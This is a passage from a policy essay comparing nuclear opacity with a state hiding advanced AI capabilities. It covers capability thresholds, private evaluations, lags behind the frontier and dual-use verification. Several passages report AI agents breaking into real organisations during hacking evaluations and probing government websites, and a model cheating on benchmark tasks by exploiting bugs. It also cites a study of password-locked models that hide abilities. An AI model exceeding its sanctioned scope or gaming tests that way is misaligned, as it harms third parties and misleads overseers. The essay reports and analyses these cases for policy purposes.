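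Latency is a stronger objection to the claim that opacity needs a yes-or-no question, or at least to that claim's importance. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has argued in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, that countries can get some of the benefits of nuclear deterrence without building weapons. A state with plenty of chips and engineers might likewise gain influence from being able to train a powerful model quickly, while truthfully saying that it hasn't done so. That policy would differ from Israel's and perhaps be riskier. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran between 2023 and 2025, lists preventive attack among the dangers of latency, and Iran has now suffered two rounds of such attacks.

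### OpenAI's "Critical" level

AI developers have set some capability thresholds of their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of dangerous capability in several fields, including cyberattack. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

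A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working code to exploit them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had judged any model to pose a critical cybersecurity risk.

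OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to take control of the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

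This is a serious objection to the third step of the argument. "Does your government have a model at the Critical level?" is a yes-or-no question, and a refusal to answer it would be meaningful. The question is coarse, but so is the nuclear one. A "yes" about nuclear weapons could mean one crude device or 200 sophisticated ones, and Israel's silence is still meaningful.

The line has other weaknesses. OpenAI decides how to interpret words such as "many" and "hardened", and for 25 days it did not know whether Astra had crossed the line. An Israeli prime minister can find out whether the country has a bomb by asking the people who built it, but the people who built Astra had to run more tests, which have their own errors. The line also covers only one field, so a government that wanted to be opaque about AI in general would need similar lines for biological weapons, automated research and anything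 else its rivals feared.

### Whether governments could adopt such a line

Governments can write thresholds into law. The NPT used a date in 1967 to decide which states counted as nuclear powers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later and 2.8 × 10^23 the year after, well below the threshold.

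A line based on capability avoids this problem but requires agreement on what to test, who runs the tests and what score counts. The Iranian precedent is discouraging, since the American and Israeli governments were close allies with access to much of the same intelligence and still drew different red lines. Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to draw the line, because policymakers prefer tangible indicators to the harder problem of working out what the other side wants. Governments might make the same mistake with AI by arguing over benchmark scores and neglecting what a rival plans to do with the model.

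Governments may not need to agree on a definition. Rabin and Warnke never agreed on what "introduce" meant in 1968, and opacity survived because both governments expected to notice a test or an announcement. OpenAI's definition of Critical is much clearer, but OpenAI could have kept Astra on its computers unannounced, and a foreign government would have had nothing as obvious to notice. For the Critical level to work as the nuclear line has worked for Israel, governments would have to tie it to an event that outsiders could see.

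### General intelligence and the chance of a sharp break

Many people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to matter more than any other milestone. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. If AGI were a clear achievement, a government could refuse to say whether it had AGI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is nothing of the kind. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy". The Manhattan Project had a sensible milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and because the bomb changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have neither feature. They sort its definitions into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

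- Some definitions depend on AI's effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But those effects depend on how society uses a system, so nobody can establish them by testing it in a laboratory.
- Other definitions require human-like understanding, which researchers can't observe directly.
- The most common kind uses benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a model much more useful.

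When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it AGI and others saw only marginal progress.

Their essay also argues that AI's economic effects will take decades, because firms and institutions adopt new technology slowly. That matters less for concealment, because a spy agency could use a secret model to break into foreign networks long before the rest of the economy had changed. Their narrower point, that people could disagree about whether the same model had crossed the line, is more relevant here.

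Capability growth so far also looks gradual. The research organisation Epoch AI compares models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, according to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*. OpenAI's o1 raised the best score by six points in December 2024, to just under 143. Eleven more record-setting models had raised it to 162.5 by June 2026, none by more than about 3.2 points.

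Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also wants to stop relying on the term AGI, but she suggests that anyone who expects a sudden change should name the milestone that would cause it (Toner, 2026). One of her examples is fully automated AI research. An AI that could do all the work of improving AI might produce a better successor, which would then do the same work faster. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would remove the bottlenecks of computing cost and real-world data, but they concede that they could be wrong and that runaway self-improvement could bring some abrupt effects.

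AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures how abrupt a jump is by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By this measure, chess programs jumped a little over five years in 2007. The Epoch index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so a five-year jump would be 70 points, compared with six points for the largest recent step.

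If one state's project made a 70-point jump in secret, whether it had happened would be a yes-or-no question that the state had good reason to leave unanswered, and the argument that AI has no threshold would fail in the case that mattered most. The evidence so far shows faster growth rather than a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers began building reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Automation of research could also arrive piecemeal, in which case even the developer might struggle to say when it was complete. Still, the 2024 change is a reason not to assume that today's rate will last.

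### How long a hidden lead lasts

Suppose a state secretly has a model 7 points ahead of the best public one. That would be a substantial lead, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which set a record of 155.1 in December 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which raised it to 162.5 six months later.

A simple calculation shows how long the lead would last. According to Epoch AI, whose analysis uses data from 1 September 2026, the best public score has risen in a nearly straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024. If the secret project stops improving, public models make up the 7 points in 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5 years, or six months. If it keeps improving at h points a year, its lead after t years is:

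lead = 7 + (h − 14) × t

The table gives results for several values of h. In the last row, the project's rate starts at 14 points a year and doubles every year, as a crude model of AI speeding up AI research.

| Secret project's rate | Lead after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points a year | 0 | −7 | −21 |
| 7 points a year | 3.5 | 0 | −7 |
| 14 points a year | 7 | 7 | 7 |
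| 21 points a year | 10.5 | 14 | 21 |
| 14 points a year, doubling annually | 8.4 | 13.2 | 39.6 |

A project that matches the public rate stays six months ahead indefinitely, but it must keep building better models in secret, so it has more to hide every year. A faster project, improving by 21 points a year, would be 18 months ahead after two years, measured at the public frontier's current rate. The result depends much more on the difference between the two rates than on the initial lead.

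The calculation assumes that one number can stand for general capability, that public progress continues at 14 points a year, that the rival has the best public model, and that nobody steals or copies the secret model. Epoch AI puts the earlier rate, for models without step-by-step reasoning, at 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 7-point lead would have lasted 14 months. In July 2026 the strongest Chinese model in Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3, about 5 points below Claude Fable 5. A rival starting from there would have about 12 points to make up, which would take more than ten months at 14 points a year.

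A nuclear weapon ages very differently. If a state built a basic fission bomb in 1967 and has maintained it since, the plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years, has lost less than 0.2% of its atoms. The conventional explosives and electronics need replacing from time to time, and the aircraft meant to carry the bomb would be obsolete. But the bomb could still destroy the centre of a city, even if every other country had invented something better, because cities have not become much harder to destroy.

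A model's weights do not wear out either. A model that could design a dangerous virus in 2026 could still do it in 2036, and a state might want to hide that for as long as it would hide a bomb. But much of a frontier model's value to a state depends on what everyone else has. OpenAI is reporting the two flaws Astra found during the V8 test to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix the flaws and users install the update, anyone who had secretly planned to use them will need new ones. As defenders get models as good as a state's secret one, they can find more of the flaws it would find.

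A government could try to get round this by refusing to say whether it had anything better than the best public model, rather than whether it had reached a particular level of capability. That yes-or-no question never goes out of date. But a "yes" could mean a lead of one point or of seventy, and rivals would have very different reasons to worry about each. The true answer could also change without the government doing anything, because a secret model could lose its lead the day a foreign company released a new product.

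## Nuclear tests and AI evaluations

Outsiders can tell when a state has crossed the nuclear threshold mainly because a test explosion is hard to hide. Developers test AI models far more often than any state has tested bombs, but an AI evaluation normally runs on computers, and outsiders may never learn of it.

### What a test explosion does

A nuclear test shows designers whether their device works and how large an explosion it makes. North Korea told China to expect about four kilotons, the equivalent of 4,000 tonnes of TNT, from its first test in October 2006, but the actual yield was less than one kiloton. The test still convinced other governments that North Korea could set off a nuclear explosion, which its announcement the year before could not do.

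Nuclear tests are hard to hide. An explosion shakes the ground and can also send sound through the air and sea and release radioactive particles and gases. In September 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, and President Harry Truman announced the explosion before the Soviet government had said anything about it.

An international network set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 now monitors for these signs. The treaty is not yet in force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so, but 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities are already operating. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), says they can detect explosions equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, about 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control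 Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the network's record, although that record would not include a test that nobody noticed.

### Possible tests that nobody can confirm

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. President Carter wrote in his diary that the cause was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". A panel of scientists advising the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion.

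There were also reasons for doubt, which Burr and Cohen (2016) set out from declassified records in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*. The satellite was more than two years past its design life, and the flash had some unusual features. American aircraft found no fallout, and a report of radioactive rain in New Zealand proved false. Carter also had much to lose from a firm answer. Six months earlier he had hosted the signing of the Egypt-Israel peace treaty, and proof of an Israeli test would have put pressure on him to impose sanctions.

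The White House appointed a second panel under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at MIT. In 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not nuclear and might have been sunlight reflected from a small meteoroid or a piece of space debris. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the report a "whitewash". He pointed to underwater sound recordings that the Naval Research Laboratory had traced to the area of South Africa's Prince Edward Islands.

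More recent work favours a test. Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer argued in 2017 that a meteoroid was much less likely than Ruina's panel had assumed. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) added evidence from the underwater recordings and from traces of iodine-131, a short-lived product of nuclear fission, in Australian sheep. But the people involved at the time still disagree. At a 2019 conference of former officials and scientists, which Cohen and Burr describe in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, the former undersecretary of energy John Deutch maintained that there had been no test, although the CIA had once put the probability of one at over 90%.

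If there was an Israeli weapon test that day, both governments could still maintain Israel's nuclear opacity because the test was never confirmed. A confirmed test would have breached their understanding of 1969.

Better instruments have not ended such disputes. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed on 17 February that its monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events there, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak for it to assess their cause with confidence. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the signal was consistent with an explosion, but that it was weak, came from a single station and could have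 been natural.

The American government also claims that China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies, cited in Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), a cavity in rock would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-tonne explosion would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. At known test sites, where analysts have recordings of earlier tests for comparison, the network may be able to detect explosions of a few tonnes or less. To improve its own detection of small nuclear blasts, the United States set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

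A state might therefore be able to hide a small test, and small tests can be useful. Liang reports that explosions below 100 tonnes can help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, and that explosions between 100 tonnes and a kiloton can help with better designs. A full test of a hydrogen bomb would be hundreds of times larger and very hard to hide.

### Bombs that need no full test

The Hiroshima bomb was a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to set off an explosive chain reaction. Engineers can test the gun with ordinary uranium, which behaves the same way mechanically but won't explode. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* explains that the laboratory's scientists tested every component but had no enriched uranium to spare for a full trial. Alan Carr, the laboratory's historian, calls the bomb's success "a mathematical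 certainty".

South Africa did the same. In 1976 its engineers tested a full-scale model with natural uranium, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. They planned a "cold" test in the Kalahari for August 1977, using a device with a depleted uranium core, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*. Soviet and American intelligence spotted the site that month. The test preparations thus drew attention to the country's programme, although the Atomic Heritage Foundation says the bomb did not require the tests.

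Even the more advanced weapons may need fewer test explosions than they once did. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992. It relies on supercomputer simulations and on experiments that blow up small amounts of plutonium without starting a chain reaction. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that modelling software will increasingly let new nuclear states avoid visible tests as well. If so, the contrast with AI is smaller than it looks. But American simulations draw on data from more than a thousand past test explosions, which a new nuclear state would not have.

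### Private evaluations

An AI evaluation runs on the same kinds of chips that serve customers, and from outside it looks like any other use of them, even when the model is attacking a practice network. A developer can run thousands of evaluations a day, and the seismic stations and sampling aircraft used to detect nuclear tests could not detect any of them.

A developer can bring in outside testers without making the results public. In June 2026 the non-profit research group METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public summary. METR (2026) writes that this requirement did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. A government could impose much stricter terms on the testing of a classified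 model.

An AI capability is much easier to conceal than a nuclear one because the owner of a secret model can test it every day without exposing it. Israel's leaders gave up full-yield testing to protect their opacity, so they have had to rely on their designers' calculations.

Privacy becomes a disadvantage if the owner wants others to believe the model is capable. A government could publish high scores, but rivals could not check them. It could let rivals question the model, but they would learn its weaknesses, and with enough of its answers they could train an imitation. It could reveal serious software flaws that the model had found, but the software's maintainers would then fix them. If it instead published a cryptographic fingerprint of a list of flaws, it could later prove that it had the list on that date, but only by revealing the list.

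A model could instead solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Anyone competent could check the proof, and the government would lose little by publishing it. But rivals could not be sure that a model had found the proof, or that the same model was good at attacking computer networks. A nuclear test also reveals information, including the bomb's approximate yield, but it does not make the next bomb less destructive.

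### What the owner knows

Even with unlimited private testing, a developer may not know how capable its model is. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model a range of software tasks, records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can run. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

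The measurement becomes less certain as models' horizons approach the length of the longest tasks in the set. The table shows METR's results for three models. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out, so METR calculated its horizon under three scoring rules, each shown in its own row.

| Model and scoring rule | Estimated horizon | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
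|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 4.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 877 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given | n/a |

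The ranges for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and for Sol are 95% confidence intervals. The interval from 13 to 11,400 hours runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. It is this wide because METR had no data on several of the longest tasks after it discarded the cheating attempts. METR does not consider any of the three figures for Sol robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend.

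A rich government could pay for a better set of tasks, but developing it would be slow, because measuring how long people need for a month-long project requires having people complete it several times. Narrower questions are easier to answer. When Astra attacked the V8 software, for example, each attempt either worked or did not. A government is therefore likely to know whether its model can do a particular thing, but to be much less sure how far the model's abilities extend.

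Poor prompting or missing tools can also make a model look weaker than it is. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic questions from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, without changing the model's weights. Software that lets a model run code, keep notes or check its own work can make a similar difference. A rival that stole the weights and had better tools might learn more about the model than its original owner knew.

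This makes official denials risky. South Africa's leaders knew their denial was false, but a government could sincerely deny having a dangerous model and learn a few months later that it was wrong, because someone had found a better way to prompt the model. Refusing to answer would be safer, although the government would not always know which capabilities it was refusing to disclose.

### When tests reached real organisations

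In the summer of 2026, AI evaluations became visible in a way few people had planned for. Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during an evaluation of their hacking ability, and moved to contain them that day. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

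Anthropic disclosed other cases on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest of those evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the public heard of it. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

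These incidents are a good objection to the claim that evaluations leave no trace. As with fallout, something escaped from a test and reached people the testers had not meant to inform. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. A government running a secret evaluation could likewise learn of an accident from the victim's announcement.

The resemblance to fallout is limited, though, because experts can learn a great deal about a weapon from its fallout. In March 1954, ash from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat. Japanese chemists found uranium-237 in the ash, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out from this that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting the ordinary uranium around its core. The United States had kept that secret. Investigators can learn much less from a break-in. It shows that the attacker could do at least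 this much, but not what else the attacker could have done, and the attacker may have been a person rather than an AI.

Attribution also depended heavily on the developers. OpenAI investigated its own agents, published what it found and let outsiders examine the case, so the public had a detailed account within six weeks of Hugging Face's disclosure. A secret government project could have shut down its agents and said nothing. Hugging Face, like the scientists who studied the Vela flash, might then have had a real signal and a few suspects but no proof.

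A nuclear explosion always releases energy that someone might detect, while an AI evaluation reaches the outside world only if its containment fails. Nobody outside the developers knows how many evaluations ran without incident. A government could lower the risk of exposure by disconnecting its test computers from every outside network. But tests on a practice network cannot show how well a model would do against a real one, so a government that badly wanted to know would be tempted to make its tests more realistic and accept some risk.

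## Products, papers and released models

A developer can keep its evaluations private, but it can rarely keep a model private for long, because training is expensive and has to be funded. Israel never needed revenue from its nuclear weapons, but a company earns nothing from customers until it lets them use its model. Any customer can then measure the model's capabilities, including one who works for a foreign government.

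### Why developers show what they have

To win customers from rivals, AI companies publish test scores and explain what their new models can do. Most large developers also publish a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and weaknesses and the tests used to find them. Papers help developers recruit researchers, many of whom prefer to work where they can publish.

Investors also want evidence of progress. Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly known as Zhipu, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the company's 2025 revenue as $105 million. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at the listing to $65 billion by mid-July. With revenue that small, shareholders are paying for future models, so the company has a strong reason to tell them when it has a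 good one.

Some developers go further and publish the weights. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most of the leading Chinese companies do this with their best models. This has won them users around the world but not much money. The six largest together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on private machines, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as they like.

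Selling access also exposes a model to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. A developer could prevent this altogether by not selling access. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese labs dispute this, and that Western developers now obscure their models' step-by-step reasoning to make copying harder.

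### Foreign governments as testers

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the model on cloud servers and tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyberattack, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained the model on their answers. CAISI had also committed to the benchmarks in advance, which kept it from picking those that made the model look weak.

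To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method that psychologists use for exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

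CAISI then compared V4 Pro with American models and found that it matched GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A developer can therefore somewhat overstate a model's capability by publishing only the results that flatter it, even if those results are accurate.

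CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It never used Z.ai's service, so the company could not see the questions or adjust the answers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two Chinese models only on cyberattacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks range from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that require at least ten years' experience. AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

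In July 2026 AISI estimated that the two models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. The table breaks down the American and British results by test.

| Model | Test | American model it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
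| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

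AISI's range of four to seven months slightly understates how far DeepSeek is behind the best models. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never been the best model at hacking. However, AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open models.

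Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general capability is about four months. Kimi K3 was about five points behind Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, which implies a similar lag. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates four to eight months, using other organisations' data for this comparison.

Testers can also work quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 attack steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 software, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.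 The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major release, according to a Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

A model might still have hidden abilities or behaviors after its weights are published. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password. Retraining such a model on a few good answers often restored the hidden ability. A government that has the weights can try this, but a customer who can only send questions to a closed model usually can't.

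### Models that outsiders cannot use

All these lags run from one public release to another, so they leave out the time a developer spends using a model before releasing it. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival releases an equally good one six months after that release. The company was ahead for nine months, but anyone comparing release dates would count six.

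A company's products can be a poor guide to the best model it has, as OpenAI's were for seven months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until 14 March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with an older, weaker model. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023 but did not confirm which model it was until the day of OpenAI's release.

Customers may also get a weaker version than the developer uses. When CAISI measured the leading American models' abilities, it tested versions with some safeguards switched off, because the public versions refuse some of the tasks.

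In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. CAISI tested it and found that it scored 80% on PortBench, compared with 42% for GLM-5.2. A Chinese institute could not have made that comparison, because it could download GLM-5.2 but had no access to Mythos Preview. American officials can therefore examine both the best models that American companies share with them and the best that Chinese companies publish.

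Mythos Preview was restricted but not secret. Anthropic published a system card for it, and AISI publicly named it as one of two models behind some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. Chinese developers could not use the model, but they knew it existed and roughly what it could do.

OpenAI has advertised a model that nobody outside the company could use. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The same model was behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Next Web reports that OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors.

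OpenAI acknowledged the model and released hundreds of samples of its work, which showed every rival that the company had a lead in mathematics. A state practicing nuclear opacity would have done neither. But outsiders could infer little from proofs about what else the model could do, and they had no other way to find out. Commercial publicity tends to reveal that a model exists but leave considerable ambiguity about its abilities.

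A government could order a company to stop making such announcements, and probably would if the model mattered enough. The company would then lose publicity that helps it raise money and hire people. It might also lose sales if customers moved to a competitor they believed was ahead. A government could compensate the company, but rivals would still notice that the announcements had suddenly stopped.

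### DeepSeek's surprise

Public information helps a government only if its officials notice it. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. A week later, the American chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called DeepSeek's model a wake-up call for American industry.

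Very little of this had been secret. DeepSeek had shown a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. The claim that it had needed only about $6 million, which caused much of the alarm, came from its technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek had published that report in December 2024, a month before the market fell. It calculated the cost as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour, and said that this excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments.

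R1 trailed the American models. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how long each open-weight model took to match a closed one. According to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a second-hand Japanese summary of his work, R1 was 130 days behind. It shocked people because a little-known Chinese company was only four months behind and seemed to have got there cheaply.

If a company that published its methods could surprise Washington, a government trying to hide its progress might keep it hidden for longer. Such a surprise would be harder to repeat today, since CAISI and AISI now test Chinese models within days or weeks of their release. Still, Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes many Americans as not yet over the shock of DeepSeek. They see that Chinese models score lower but wonder whether China has a secret advantage that the benchmarks miss, a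 possibility that no evaluation of a released model can rule out.

### When military and civilian AI look alike

A rival that knew exactly what each product could do might still not know how the armed forces were using it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives the fullest account of this problem, although it was written to explain why states have managed to limit some weapons by treaty and not others. It classifies technologies by two properties.

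The first is distinguishability, how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions develop separately, how their owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. If the two are hard to tell apart, a state needs intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration is high when the technology has many uses and each additional use is cheap. Inspections then become dangerous for the host, because an inspector checking one thing also sees many others.

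Vaynman and Volpe apply these properties to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of the technologies changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| Category | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | Rockets since 1970; space technology from 1957 to 1970 | States reached agreements |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | Air defence, aeroplanes, helicopters, airships, armoured vehicles, artillery, explosives, cruise missiles, early drones, modern firearms, lasers, machine guns, ships, railcars, submarines, torpedoes | Many agreements, which states checked with their own intelligence or with restricted inspections |
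| Hard to tell apart, few uses | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biotechnology before 1953, early firearms, early long-range rockets, hypersonic vehicles | Agreements in three of the six cases |
| Hard to tell apart, many uses: the "dead zone" | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with serious verification problems |

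A technology can change category when its military and civilian versions become easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. American satellites could tell them apart, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspections.

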